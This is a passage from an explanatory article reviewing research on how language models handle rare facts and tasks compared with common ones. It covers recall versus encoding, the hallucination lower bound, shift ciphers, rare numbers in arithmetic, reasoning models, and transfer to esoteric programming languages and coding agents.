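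By this measure, the frequency of a subject was the strongest predictor of whether a model learned and retained it. The models often learned common subjects in one pass and forgot them in a later one, but rarely reached 60 percent on rare subjects. Average scores, however, improved by similar amounts on rare and common subjects. At the best point in training, the gains on rare and common subjects were, respectively, 9 and 7 points for OLMo, 3 and 3 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 11 and 12 for the smaller Llama model. All three models had started about 16 points lower on rare subjects, so after similar gains fewer of those subjects reached 60 percent. Further training did not close the gap, but the experiment is weaker evidence that rare subjects are harder to teach. The researchers also updated only a small set of added parameters, and training the whole model might work better.

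Giving the models the right page to read nearly removed the difference between common and rare subjects. OLMo then scored 64 percent on common subjects and 61 percent on rare ones, and the larger Llama model did slightly better on the rare ones.

### Facts seen exactly once

Even a model that forgot nothing and had unlimited capacity would make mistakes about facts missing from its training data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on such mistakes that depends on how many facts appear exactly once in that data. The proof extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and applies to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further.

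The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, there are probably many others that have not appeared yet. The share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once estimates the probability that the next fact will be new. A model that has never seen a fact with no pattern behind it, such as a birthday, can only guess or give a response such as "I don't know." A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, gives such responses only as often as they appear in that text and otherwise guesses.

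With a probability of at least 99 percent over the random choice of facts and training examples,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated.

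Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays. It mentions the birthdays of 20 million people once each and those of 4 million better-known people 20 times each. Then s is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 0.20, and E is 364, the number of wrong dates in a year. The limit is

error rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ

A well-calibrated base model would therefore get at least about 18 percent of birthdays wrong. This example assumes that every statement is true and takes the same form, that birthdays are random and unrelated, and that the text never says a birthday is unknown. It also assumes that each question comes up as often in use as in training, so most questions concern the better-known people. If every person were equally likely to come up, the calculation would have to change, because 83 percent of the people in the example appear only once.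 The theorem also needs a lot of data to be useful, since with only 10,000 statements the third term would be 0.90 and the limit would be meaningless.

The unavoidable errors in this theorem concern facts the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can come close to the limit, so in principle a single exposure is enough to learn a fact. The experiments on forgetting and thresholds show that actual training falls far short of this. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* notes that references to books and articles usually appear more than once, so its statistical argument gives no reason to expect pretrained models to invent them. Invented references probably have other causes, such as limited capacity or poor recall.

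Later training can reduce these errors by teaching a model to say that it doesn't know. But most benchmarks score that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so a model scores best by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90 percent confident, and deducting 9 points for each wrong answer. The net score on AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50 percent.

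### Stored in one wording, asked in another

A model may also store a fact in a form that it can't use to answer questions. In an earlier paper in their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained models on one biography each of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of these people and tested them on the other half. The models could reproduce the biographies but answered almost none of the test questions correctly, regardless of model size or training time. Accuracy rose sharply when the pretraining data contained several biographies of each person, with different wording or sentence order.

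The researchers examined the models' internal representations to find out why. When the wording of the biographies varied, the models linked nearly all of a person's details to the name. Without that variation, the details were spread across the words of the biography, so the models did not retrieve them when a question gave only the name. The 2024 experiments showed that facts in a single wording take up slightly more of a model's capacity than facts in many wordings, because the model also memorizes the sentences, and that this capacity is largely wasted if the model can't use the facts.

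This probably affects rare facts more than common ones, because a fact that appears in few documents also tends to appear in few wordings. But when the researchers included questions and answers about some of the people in pretraining, instead of leaving them for fine-tuning, the models correctly answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other people, even when each person had only one biography. Varied biographies of some people, whom the researchers called celebrities, also improved accuracy on people who had only one. Developers now use some of these remedies, often rewriting text with other models and adding questions and answers before the final stages of training.

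### Encoding and recall in the leading models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* measures encoding and recall separately in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its test, WikiProfile, has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test encoding, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia text that comes before the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it either to complete the next sentence or to answer a question about it. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task, without thinking. To test recall, they asked four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two gave the first item in the fact and asked for the second (where Oasis first played), and two did the reverse (which band first played at the Boardwalk). They counted the fact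 as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

Model size mostly affected encoding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had failed to encode fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. These averages include popular facts, so the researchers also compared the fifth of the facts from the most viewed pages with the fifth from the least viewed. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

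| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded and could recall about 84 percent of the popular facts and 60 percent of the rare ones (the product of the first two rows). This 24-point gap would shrink by only about 3 points if the model had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, but by about 20 points if it had recalled them equally well.

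The definitions somewhat exaggerate the contrast. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests with plenty of context, but as known only if it passes all four tests with very little context. Popular and rare facts also can't differ as much on an easy test, because the model scores close to 100 percent on both. Still, the large gap in recall is evidence that Gemini 3 Pro has stored many rare facts that it does not reliably produce when asked.

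The reverse questions support the same explanation. Most models did worse on them than on direct questions, but they could recognize answers that they couldn't produce. When the researchers offered several possible answers, the models did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better.

The facts all come from Wikipedia, which many developers favor when choosing training data, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to other sources. Even a little-read Wikipedia article is far from the rarest material on the web, and page views are a poor guide to how often a rare subject appears in training data. The leading models of 2026 still get most of Li's hardest questions wrong, and they may never have encoded many of the facts needed to answer them.

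### What thinking adds

Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 points on popular ones, which narrowed the gap from 21.4 points to 12.5. Rare facts gained more points because the model had failed to recall more of them without thinking. Thinking corrected only 55 percent of those failures, compared with about 73 percent of the failures on popular facts. As a result, the model failed to recall rare facts about four times as often as popular ones with thinking, up from 2.4 times without it.

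These questions require no calculation or chain of steps, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. With thinking, the thinking-optimized models recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that thinking mostly helps models recall stored facts and only occasionally helps them work out missing ones.

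In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why thinking helps models recall facts. They tested three models, with and without thinking, on 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book tests. With up to 100 attempts per question, the models found the correct answer to noticeably more questions when they could think first. Thinking did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

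Part of the benefit of thinking comes from generating more text, which gives the model more computation before it answers. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6 percent without thinking and 26.2 percent with this filler. Using the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. The benefit on this benchmark grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined, and filler never helped as much as real thinking.

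The rest of the benefit comes from what the model writes while thinking. It often mentions facts related to the question, and these seem to make the answer easier to find. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the remaining ones with thinking turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit.

One risk of this method is that the model may invent some of the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that final answers were more often wrong when the thinking contained invented facts, and that they could raise accuracy by choosing attempts without any. Invented facts may be one reason why thinking corrects a smaller share of failures on rare facts, since an obscure subject usually has fewer well-documented facts around it for the model to draw on. This is a guess, because the researchers did not report results by popularity.

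### When sources disagree

Sources give different accounts of some facts, and a model may have learned only the more common one. Pan and colleagues test this with ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions that have conflicting answers on the web. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27.

To find these cases, they used a language model to search the pages that a quality filter had rejected for pairs that gave incompatible accounts of the same thing. They sampled 4,127 such pairs and generated two questions from each. An automated web search then looked for authoritative support for each account, and human reviewers checked what remained. 32 models answered the questions without documents or search, with thinking on by default. An answer was complete if it gave every verified account and nothing false, partial if it gave only some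 of them and nothing false, and failed if it gave none or included anything false.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

The three best models nearly always gave at least one verified account, but gave both on only about half of the questions. The low failure rates agree with WikiProfile's finding that leading models have encoded most of the facts on such tests. However, the facts tested may not be as rare as the questions' origin suggests. Mother Teresa is very well known, and Pan and colleagues kept a question only if authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, supported each account, which rules out facts that appear only on obscure pages.

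To relate these results to exposure, the researchers counted how many documents in their collection of rejected pages supported each account. When the more common account had one standard deviation more support, failures were about 10 points less frequent and partial answers about 14 points more frequent, so complete answers were about 4 points less frequent. When the less common account had one standard deviation more support, complete answers were about 15 points more frequent and partial answers about 15 points less frequent, with almost no change in failures. In these correlations, which are based on a proxy corpus, exposure to the more common account predicts whether a model gives any correct answer, and exposure to the less common one predicts whether it gives both.

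A partial answer does not prove that the model lacks the other account. It may have stored both and left one out because it treated the other as correct, which would be reasonable for a date of birth. Pan and colleagues describe two cases in which a model gave both accounts with thinking off, but treated one as the consensus and dropped the other with thinking on. Thinking generally helped the larger models, raising the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models in the comparison.

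Models also differ in which accounts they recall. Choosing the best of the 32 answers to each question would give complete answers to 81.2 percent of the questions and no failures. For the other 206 questions, no model gave every account.

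## Does reasoning also work better with common terms and tasks?

In studies from 2022 and 2023, language models did far better with common numbers than with rare ones, and far better with common versions of simple tasks. A product, unlike a stranger's birthday, can be worked out, so a model that had learned how to multiply should have little extra trouble with rare numbers. Newer models that reason before answering have closed most of the gap between common and rare versions of a task, although part of it returned when researchers made the problems harder. No published study appears to have repeated these comparisons on the leading models of late 2026.

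### Multiplying by 24 and by 23

Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and two smaller GPT-Neo models. They asked questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with up to 16 solved examples in the prompt. The first number was below 100 and the second ran from 1 to 50, which made 5,000 questions. For each first number, they compared each model's average accuracy with how often that number appears in the Pile, the corpus on which all three models trained. GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, which is less common.

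The performance gap is the difference in accuracy between the most and least frequent 10 percent of terms, which here are roughly the ten most common and ten least common numbers in first position. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 35.9 percent of the multiplication questions correctly, with a gap of 77.6 points. It must therefore have been right at least 77.6 percent of the time for the most common numbers and at most 22.4 percent for the least common. On addition, its accuracy was 88.2 percent and the gap was 16.8 points.

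Even the "rare" numbers each appeared millions of times in GPT-J's training data, but sums that use them may have been rare. The researchers also counted how often the first number appears within five words of the correct answer. By that count, the multiplication gap was 89.9 points, as one would expect if GPT-J had memorized some of the products.

They ran similar tests on units of time, counting how often each number appears near the name of the unit.

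| Task | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap, 2 examples | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4% | 58.0 | 42.8% | 80.1 |
| Years to months | 21.8% | 58.0 | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5% | 38.8 | 100.0% | 0.0 |

More examples made GPT-J much better at converting hours to minutes, but mostly for common numbers, so the gap between common and rare numbers grew. The gap disappeared only for converting decades to years.

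### Common numbers are also easier numbers

Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to reason should do about as well with rare numbers as with common ones. They do not claim that frequency causes the gap between the two. The confounding described earlier could also explain it, because small and round numbers are both common in text and easier to multiply. Multiplying 43 by 7 takes two one-digit products (7 × 3 and 7 × 4), while multiplying 43 by 87 takes four.

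Suppose a model follows the multiplication method taught in schools and gets each one-digit product right 80 percent of the time, whatever the digits. If it always added correctly, it would be right about 64 percent of the time when multiplying by 7, which takes two such products (0.8²), and 41 percent of the time when multiplying by 87, which takes four (0.8⁴). The model would show a 23-point gap with no frequency effect, even though it used the right method throughout. A gap is therefore weak evidence that a model does not reason.

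Comparing 24 with 23 is fairer, because both have two digits. But this is one pair out of about a hundred numbers, and 24 is still somewhat easier, since one can multiply by 12 and double the result. Converting decades to years is better evidence, because it only requires adding a zero, which is as easy for 47 as for 20. With two examples, the gap was still 38.8 points. Frequency itself may have mattered there, although each group in the comparison held at most ten numbers. With eight examples, GPT-J was right 99.6 percent of the time, and the choice of number no longer made a difference.

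*Pythia* (2023), which trained a family of models of different sizes on the same text in the same order, repeated the arithmetic tests on copies of the models saved during training. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters rarely answered correctly, whether the numbers were common or rare. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers widened as training went on. When comparing models, a growing gap can be a sign of progress, because a model that fails every question has no gap. The tests don't help separate the effect of frequency from that of difficulty, since the common numbers were also the easy ones at every stage.

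A causal test would have to change the frequencies without changing the difficulty of the problems. *Pythia* includes a similar experiment on gender stereotypes, in which the last 7 percent of training was rerun with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. The models' choices on a test of gender stereotypes became less stereotyped. For arithmetic, researchers could take two-digit numbers of similar size, choose half of them at random, and add training text that mentions only those. If accuracy rose only for the chosen numbers, frequency would be the cause. Researchers would also need to compare extra mentions in dates and prices with extra mentions in worked arithmetic problems, to separate the effect of familiarity with a number from the effect of practice in multiplying it.

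The numbers would also have to be tokenized similarly. Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that a leading model's arithmetic depended on how its tokenizer split numbers, and *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists tokenization alongside frequency as something comparisons of numerical answers must control for.

Researchers have changed frequencies in this way only for small models trained only on arithmetic. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a model that failed on sums where a carried 1 passes along many digits, as in 55555 + 44446 = 100001. In random ten-digit sums, the longest of these chains occur about three times in 10,000. When the researchers built these and other rare cases into 60 percent of the training data, the model made fewer errors. These sums are harder than most,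 but since more exposure helped, low exposure was at least part of the problem.

### Common and rare versions of a task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) controlled for difficulty by comparing versions of a task that need almost the same steps. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and separately examined how common the task is, how probable the input text is, and how probable the correct answer is.

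The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common in the web corpus C4 than the other 22 possible shifts. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums.

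The researchers told the models which shift to use, gave them an example, and asked them to decode 100 ordinary sentences from news articles. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of them with a shift of 1, 76 percent with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3 percent with any other shift, including 2 percent with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 decoded 21 percent with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

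This is much stronger evidence than the multiplication gap. A shift of 2 can hardly be more difficult than both a shift of 1 and a shift of 3, so the most likely cause of the failure is lack of practice. Performance does not match frequency perfectly, because a shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4 but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data, which is secret, may have a different mix of documents from C4.

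They found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks. GPT-4's accuracy was:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from a list of words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Apply a formula to a number | 33% (9/5 x + 32) | 0% (7/5 x + 31) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Encode a sentence in a play language | 39% (Pig Latin) | 13% (an invented variant) |

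The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so many web pages give pairs of numbers that fit it. Taking the second letter of a word is arguably a little harder than taking the first, but GPT-4 could spell 99.9 percent of a sample of 1,000 words, so it could produce their second letters. For sorting, alphabetical order appears in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82 percent) and descending order (80 percent), so going backwards is not difficult in itself, at least with numbers.

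Because GPT-4's training data is secret, these are still correlations with a public corpus. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) controlled the training data completely by training small models from scratch. The models learned to apply two operations in sequence to a string of letters. One operation shifted each letter 13 places in the alphabet, and the other moved each letter one position along the string. Models solved every problem of the kinds they had trained on. But when training included three of the four possible sequences, they solved only 0.01 percent of problems of the fourth kind. The model learned the new kind quickly with further training in which it made up about 0.015 percent of the data. In these models, absence from the training data caused the failure. How far this holds for models with broad pretraining depends on how skills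 carry over from common material, including between programming languages.

### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. McCoy and colleagues made unlikely sentences by replacing some words in ordinary ones and then shuffling the result, as in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences and 13 percent of the unlikely ones, although the letter-by-letter procedure is the same for both. When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 percent of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53 percent if it was an unlikely one.

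The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, before the model sees the input. In a cipher it should make no difference, because only one answer fits the input and P(input | answer) is zero for all the others. But a trained model's estimates are never exact, so wrong answers keep some probability. Suppose a model treats the encoded text as six times more likely to come from the correct sentence than from a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 20 times more common as English. The wrong sentence then scores higher, by 20 to 6. The researchers do not claim that models carry out this calculation, only that their errors follow its pattern. In one case with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." when the correct answer was "Well, it was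 not exactly planned from the beginning".

The probability of the input had a weaker effect. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, it got 21 percent of the likely sentences right and 11 percent of the unlikely ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The researchers had predicted the weaker effect, because an unusual input should cause trouble only when the task requires the model to have learned something about those particular words.

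All of these tests used plain prompts that didn't ask the models to work step by step. That was reasonable for the researchers' purpose, since they claimed only that some versions are harder for models than others. But it means the very low scores on rare versions were not the best GPT-4 could do.

### Models that think first

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to think before it answers. The model scored about the same on the common and rare versions of all five tasks tested. It could form a word from the second letters of a list of words 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for GPT-4.

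Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with "i", so the order depended on the later letters, and o1-preview then did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. For the cipher task, they compared a shift of 13 with the much rarer shift of 12. The model did about equally well on both when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but it did better with 13 when the answer was less likely. It also used far more thinking tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and second-letter tasks than on the common versions, though its accuracy was almost the same. Token use differed little on the other three tasks.

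The probability of the answer still had a large effect. In the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 92 percent for the most likely sentences to 47 percent for the least likely.

A controlled experiment suggests one way that reinforcement learning could help with rare tasks. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), researchers trained models to multiply, using texts that mostly gave only the answer. In some runs, just 10 or 25 percent of the texts included the steps. After this training, the models' most likely responses were almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100 percent, and the responses became longer. Rewarding correct answers seems to have made writing out the steps, which was rare in the data, the models' usual method. Reinforcement learning worked only if the earlier training had given the model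 some grasp of the task.

Writing out the steps helps even in a model without this training. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on shift ciphers with 25 texts of real words and 25 of nonsense words. GPT-4o listed the letters one by one when decoding but gave only the result when encoding.

| GPT-4o's accuracy | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
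|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding real words, with steps | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding nonsense words, with steps | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding real words, without steps | 64% | 0% | 0% |

With steps, the rarer shifts went from impossible to fairly reliable on real words. On nonsense words, accuracy was low for every shift, and the common shift had no advantage. The differences between shifts in that row amount to two or three texts, so they are probably due to chance. The comparison between encoding and decoding is rough, since the two directions may differ in other ways, but it fits the results for o1-preview, in which thinking helped more with rare tasks than with unlikely answers.

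### How much of the effect is left

Reasoning models may do almost as well on rare versions of a simple task as on common ones. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on all 25 shifts of the alphabet, with 25 seven-letter words for each. Working step by step, the largest Llama 3.1 model decoded 44.2 percent of the words and GPT-4o 79.5 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, decoded 98.4 percent with its thinking set to high.

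The paper does not list o3-mini's accuracy for each shift, but the model's overall accuracy of 98.4 percent limits how much better it could have done on the common shifts. It made 10 mistakes in 625 words. If all ten were on the 22 less common shifts, it would still have been right 98.2 percent of the time on those, so the common shifts had an advantage of at most 1.8 points. With thinking set to low, it made 40 mistakes, so the advantage was at most 7.3 points. In 2023, GPT-4 had failed almost completely on the less common shifts, although it was decoding whole sentences, which is harder.

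Chen and her or his colleagues' words were all likely ones, so these scores give no information about unlikely answers.

There is little evidence on uncommon terms for models after o1-preview. *CipherBank* (2025) found that the models in its error analysis, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, often got names wrong in two of its harder ciphers. This fits the pattern of models doing worse on uncommon terms, since context gives little help with a name. Musawi and Lu found that when decoded words were nonsense, QwQ-32B, a small reasoning model, kept returning to them because they were not English, and ran out of tokens before answering.

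Newer models do so well on simple tasks that the old tests may no longer be able to detect an effect. For example, GPT-4 sometimes counted 30 letters in a list of 29, and 30 is the more common number in text. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six recent models on a similar task, and their accuracy rose from 80.3 percent without reasoning to 99.3 percent with high reasoning. Two Claude models were right all 500 times in both settings. The study did not compare common counts with rare ones, and a model that is always right would show no difference anyway. Measuring any remaining effect in the leading models would require harder problems, matched in difficulty, like those on which the gap reappeared in o1-preview.

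For tasks with an exact procedure, a model can also avoid the problem by writing a program. Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o for a Python function along with its answer. The model's own answers were often wrong, particularly for nonsense words, but every function gave the correct result when run, regardless of the shift or the words.

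## When do skills learned on common material carry over to rare material?

A skill carries over when a model can connect the rare material to something it already knows well. In tests from 2025 and 2026, skills carried over best when the model could also check its work quickly and was strong enough to use the results. Without these advantages, models often failed at rare versions of tasks they could do almost perfectly in common form.

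### Facts come from particular documents, procedures from many

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that skills can carry over. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they searched for the training documents behind the answers of two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

The most direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare. Nobody could afford to do this for millions of documents, so the researchers used influence functions, which estimate the result from a model that has already been trained. The method asks how training on the document pushes each parameter, and whether those pushes make the answer more probable. In symbols,

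influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the model's error on document x, and f is the log-probability of the answer. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, which lists how much the quantity after it would change if each parameter changed slightly. H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training error curves. This matters because the same push moves some parameters much further than others. As a check, the researchers removed the most influential examples from a model's fine-tuning data and retrained it, and accuracy fell by more than when they removed the same number at random.

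Scoring the whole training set for one question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents containing 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the tallest mountain is, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved finding the slope of a line through two points, solving linear equations, or doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

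In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document that influenced the model's answer to one question tended to influence its answers to other questions of the same type with different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. The slope of a line is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) whatever the points are. Documents that gave this formula or a program for it were among the 100 most influential for each of the 20 slope questions with the larger model, and for 16 of the 20 with the smaller one. One of these documents contained a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

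The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. Some of the steps appeared elsewhere in the sample, at least for arithmetic, but the documents containing them had little influence.

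A model that works this way does not need to have seen a particular calculation if it has seen enough others of the same kind, so it could handle a rare case of a common procedure. But Ruis and colleagues do not claim that reasoning is free of frequency effects like those in arithmetic with rare numbers. Their sample may have missed rarer documents with more influence, they ignored the fine-tuning data, and they tested easy tasks that the models already did well. Most importantly, the shared influence appeared only within a task, so the study is evidence that skills carry over from one set of numbers to another, but not that they carry over from one kind of problem to another.

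### How much exposure a rare context needs

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested transfer more directly by controlling everything their models learned. They trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated arithmetic word problems and no other text.

Each problem begins as a set of quantities linked by arithmetic operations. A template then turns these into a story, whose setting the researchers call a context. In one context the quantities are animals in zoos, and in another they are schools in different cities. The same calculation can appear in both, so a model that has learned it from zoo problems only has to recognize it when the quantities have different names.

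In pretraining, the zoo problems needed between 2 and 20 operations. The school problems needed only 2 and made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of the data, depending on the model. Every model then went through RL on about 200,000 problems of up to 20 operations, half of them about zoos and half about schools. The researchers tested the models on school problems and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 128 attempts got every step and the final answer right.

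The models with 0 or 0.1 percent exposure to school problems in pretraining did not learn to solve the longer ones during RL, but those with 1 percent exposure did, even when the problems needed 20 operations, ten times as many as any school problem in pretraining. A likely explanation is that RL can only reinforce successful attempts, so a model that never solves a school problem has nothing to learn from. Consistent with this, rewards during training stayed flat for the models with the least exposure and rose for the others.

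The amount of exposure needed also depended on what the rare examples covered. In another experiment, school problems ranging from 2 to 20 operations made up only 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, and the models still improved substantially on school problems when RL used only zoo problems. When pretraining included only two-operation school problems, at 1 percent of the data, the models improved little if school problems made up 0 or 1 percent of the RL data. At 10 percent, the share of problems solved rose by more than 76 points.

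The 1 percent figure does not apply to real training data. One percent of Olmo 3's pretraining would be about 59 billion tokens, and even mathematical web pages made up less than 1 percent of the text its developers started from. Language models are still useful in many specialties that each make up less than 1 percent of their training data, because a real corpus contains a great deal of related text. A large model given an unusual problem about schools has already been trained on many other documents that mention schools, while in this experiment schools appeared only in the rare problems.

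The threshold may also depend on the amount of text rather than its share. Here, 1 percent was up to 100 million tokens, which is a lot for such a small model. Larger models may need less, as Gu and colleagues found for facts. Zhao and colleagues' small models learned a missing kind of problem when it made up a far smaller share of their further training. RL probably needs some earlier competence to build on in other settings too, as it did in the multiplication experiment.

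### Python problems in five strange languages

Programming languages are good for testing transfer in large models because researchers can set the same problem in a common language and a rare one and check both answers by running the code. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) used five esoteric languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. They wrote 80 problems, ranging from adding two integers to classical algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. A program had to pass six tests to count as a solution.

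They gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, the language's documentation in the prompt. The table gives the best score any model reached with any of five prompting methods.

| Language | GitHub repositories | How programs work | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | Ordinary commands and variables | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | Eight symbols move along a tape of numbers and change them | 6.2% |
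| Whitespace | 125 | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | The program is a grid, and execution can move in four directions | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | Functions act on other functions, without variables | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | The program is a play whose characters set each other's values | 2.5% |

The counts include only repositories that their owners tagged with the language's name, so the true numbers are higher. By this measure, Python has between 340 and over 60,000 times as many repositories as each of the esoteric languages.

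The models solved only a few problems, all among the 20 easiest. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one point on average. GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 rose from 2.5 to 11.2 percent when it could see the interpreter's output and try up to five times, but adding a second model to criticize the code did not raise the score further.

GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. Its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs usually ran but often gave the wrong result. In the other three languages, between 70 and 100 percent of its attempts failed before running. Its Whitespace programs, for example, contained visible characters, which the interpreter rejects. Sharma and Chopra attribute the difference to how scarce the languages are, but Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98, so scarcity can't be the whole explanation.

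### The same problems with tools

The results were very different when models could work as agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the same 80 problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents could save files, run programs as often as they liked, and reuse earlier work on later problems. They had a short reference guide to the language and could submit up to three programs per problem, and they learned how many of the six hidden tests each one passed.

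| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

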